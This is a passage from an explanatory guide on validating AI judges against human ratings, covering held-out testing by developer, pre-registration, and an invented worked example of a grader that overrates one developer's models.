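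The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises from half of the labels to three quarters. Judging may well be easier when it means checking an answer against a known solution or recognizing an obviously harmful reply. A team can estimate the saving from its first few hundred labels by squaring the correlation between the judge's scores and those labels.

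### Testing on held-out systems

Labeling every new system is too expensive for many uses, so teams will keep using graders alone. The most direct evidence that this is safe comes from testing the grader on systems that were not used to build, tune or choose it.

A useful test divides the data by system instead of by item, and preferably by developer. If a team develops a grader on two models and tests it on a third from the same family, the test may only confirm that the grader works well on that family. Newer systems make a harder and more relevant test than a random selection of old ones. The held-out systems should also be about as close to each other in quality as the systems the grader will compare in practice.

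The team should finalize the model, prompt, scoring rule and analysis before it looks at any human ratings of the held-out systems. If it then changes the prompt because the result was disappointing, those systems become development data, and the next version must be validated on new ones.

If a team has too few systems to set any aside for testing, it can leave out one developer's systems at a time, search for the best prompt on the rest, and test that prompt on the systems left out. The search has to be repeated each time because a prompt chosen using all the systems would have been picked partly for its performance on the test systems. The search may pick different prompts in different rounds, so the result describes the search procedure more than the prompt the team finally adopts.

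### A sample report

Marker is an invented AI judge that scores answers to customer-service questions from 0 to 100. Its makers tried six prompts on twelve models from four invented developers and kept the prompt with the highest tau. Each model answered the same 400 questions, and people rated every answer. Each model's average human rating has a standard error of about 1 point.

| Development system | Human average | Marker average | Difference |
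|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-L | 81 | 83 | +2 |
| Birch-L | 79 | 80 | +1 |
| Alder-M | 78 | 81 | +3 |
| Dogwood-L | 76 | 77 | +1 |
| Birch-M | 75 | 74 | −1 |
| Cedar-L | 73 | 82 | +9 |
| Alder-S | 72 | 73 | +1 |
| Dogwood-M | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| Cedar-M | 69 | 78 | +9 |
| Birch-S | 67 | 69 | +2 |
| Cedar-S | 65 | 70 | +5 |
| Dogwood-S | 48 | 52 | +4 |

The makers then fixed the prompt and collected ratings for nine new models. Eight come from three new developers, and the ninth comes from Cedar.

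| Held-out system | Human average | Marker average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm-L | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Fir-L | 77 | 75 | −2 |
| Elm-M | 76 | 79 | +3 |
| Cedar-XL | 75 | 83 | +8 |
| Gum-L | 74 | 76 | +2 |
| Fir-M | 71 | 70 | −1 |
| Gum-M | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Elm-S | 66 | 68 | +2 |
| Fir-S | 64 | 69 | +5 |

The p-values below are exact and one-sided. The intervals come from the Fisher-type formula and treat the systems as independent.

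| Systems compared | Reversed pairs | Tau | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 development systems | 10 of 66 | 0.70 | 0.05% | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Without the outlier, Dogwood-S | 10 of 55 | 0.64 | 0.3% | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| Without Alder | 7 of 36 | 0.61 | 1.2% | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Without Birch | 5 of 36 | 0.72 | 0.3% | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Without Cedar | 1 of 36 | 0.94 | 0.002% | 0.83 to 0.98 |
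| Without Dogwood | 7 of 36 | 0.61 | 1.2% | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| All 9 held-out systems | 7 of 36 | 0.61 | 1.2% | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Held-out systems without Cedar-XL | 4 of 28 | 0.71 | 0.7% | 0.24 to 0.91 |

The first p-value needs a Bonferroni correction for the six prompts, which raises it to 0.3%, so a worthless judge remains very unlikely. Pearson's coefficient for the twelve systems is 0.93, but it falls to 0.79 without Dogwood-S, which is 3.7 median absolute deviations below the median. The twelve systems come from only four developers. If systems from the same developer resemble one another as much as in the earlier safety data, the twelve count as about nine independent systems, and the first interval widens to 0.27–0.89.

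Leaving out each developer in turn reveals that Marker's main fault is overrating Cedar's models. Nine of the ten reversed pairs involve a Cedar model, and Marker scores Cedar's models about 8 points above their human averages, compared with less than 2 points for other developers' models. The held-out test supports this reading, because Marker also overrated Cedar-XL by 8 points.

The tau of 0.94 without Cedar is too optimistic because the makers chose which developer to remove after seeing the results. The held-out value of 0.71 without Cedar-XL is a fairer estimate for models from other developers, although its interval is wide.

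The makers had also decided in advance to check separately the pairs that Marker scored more than 4 points apart. The eight held-out models from new developers formed 16 such pairs, and Marker ordered all of them correctly. It got only 8 of the 12 closer pairs right. The 16 pairs share eight models, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent successes.

On this evidence, the makers could reasonably use Marker for a first screening of models from developers other than Cedar when the models' average scores differ by more than 4 points. For closer pairs, and for any comparison that includes a Cedar model, they should label a random sample of answers from both models and use the labels to correct Marker's scores.
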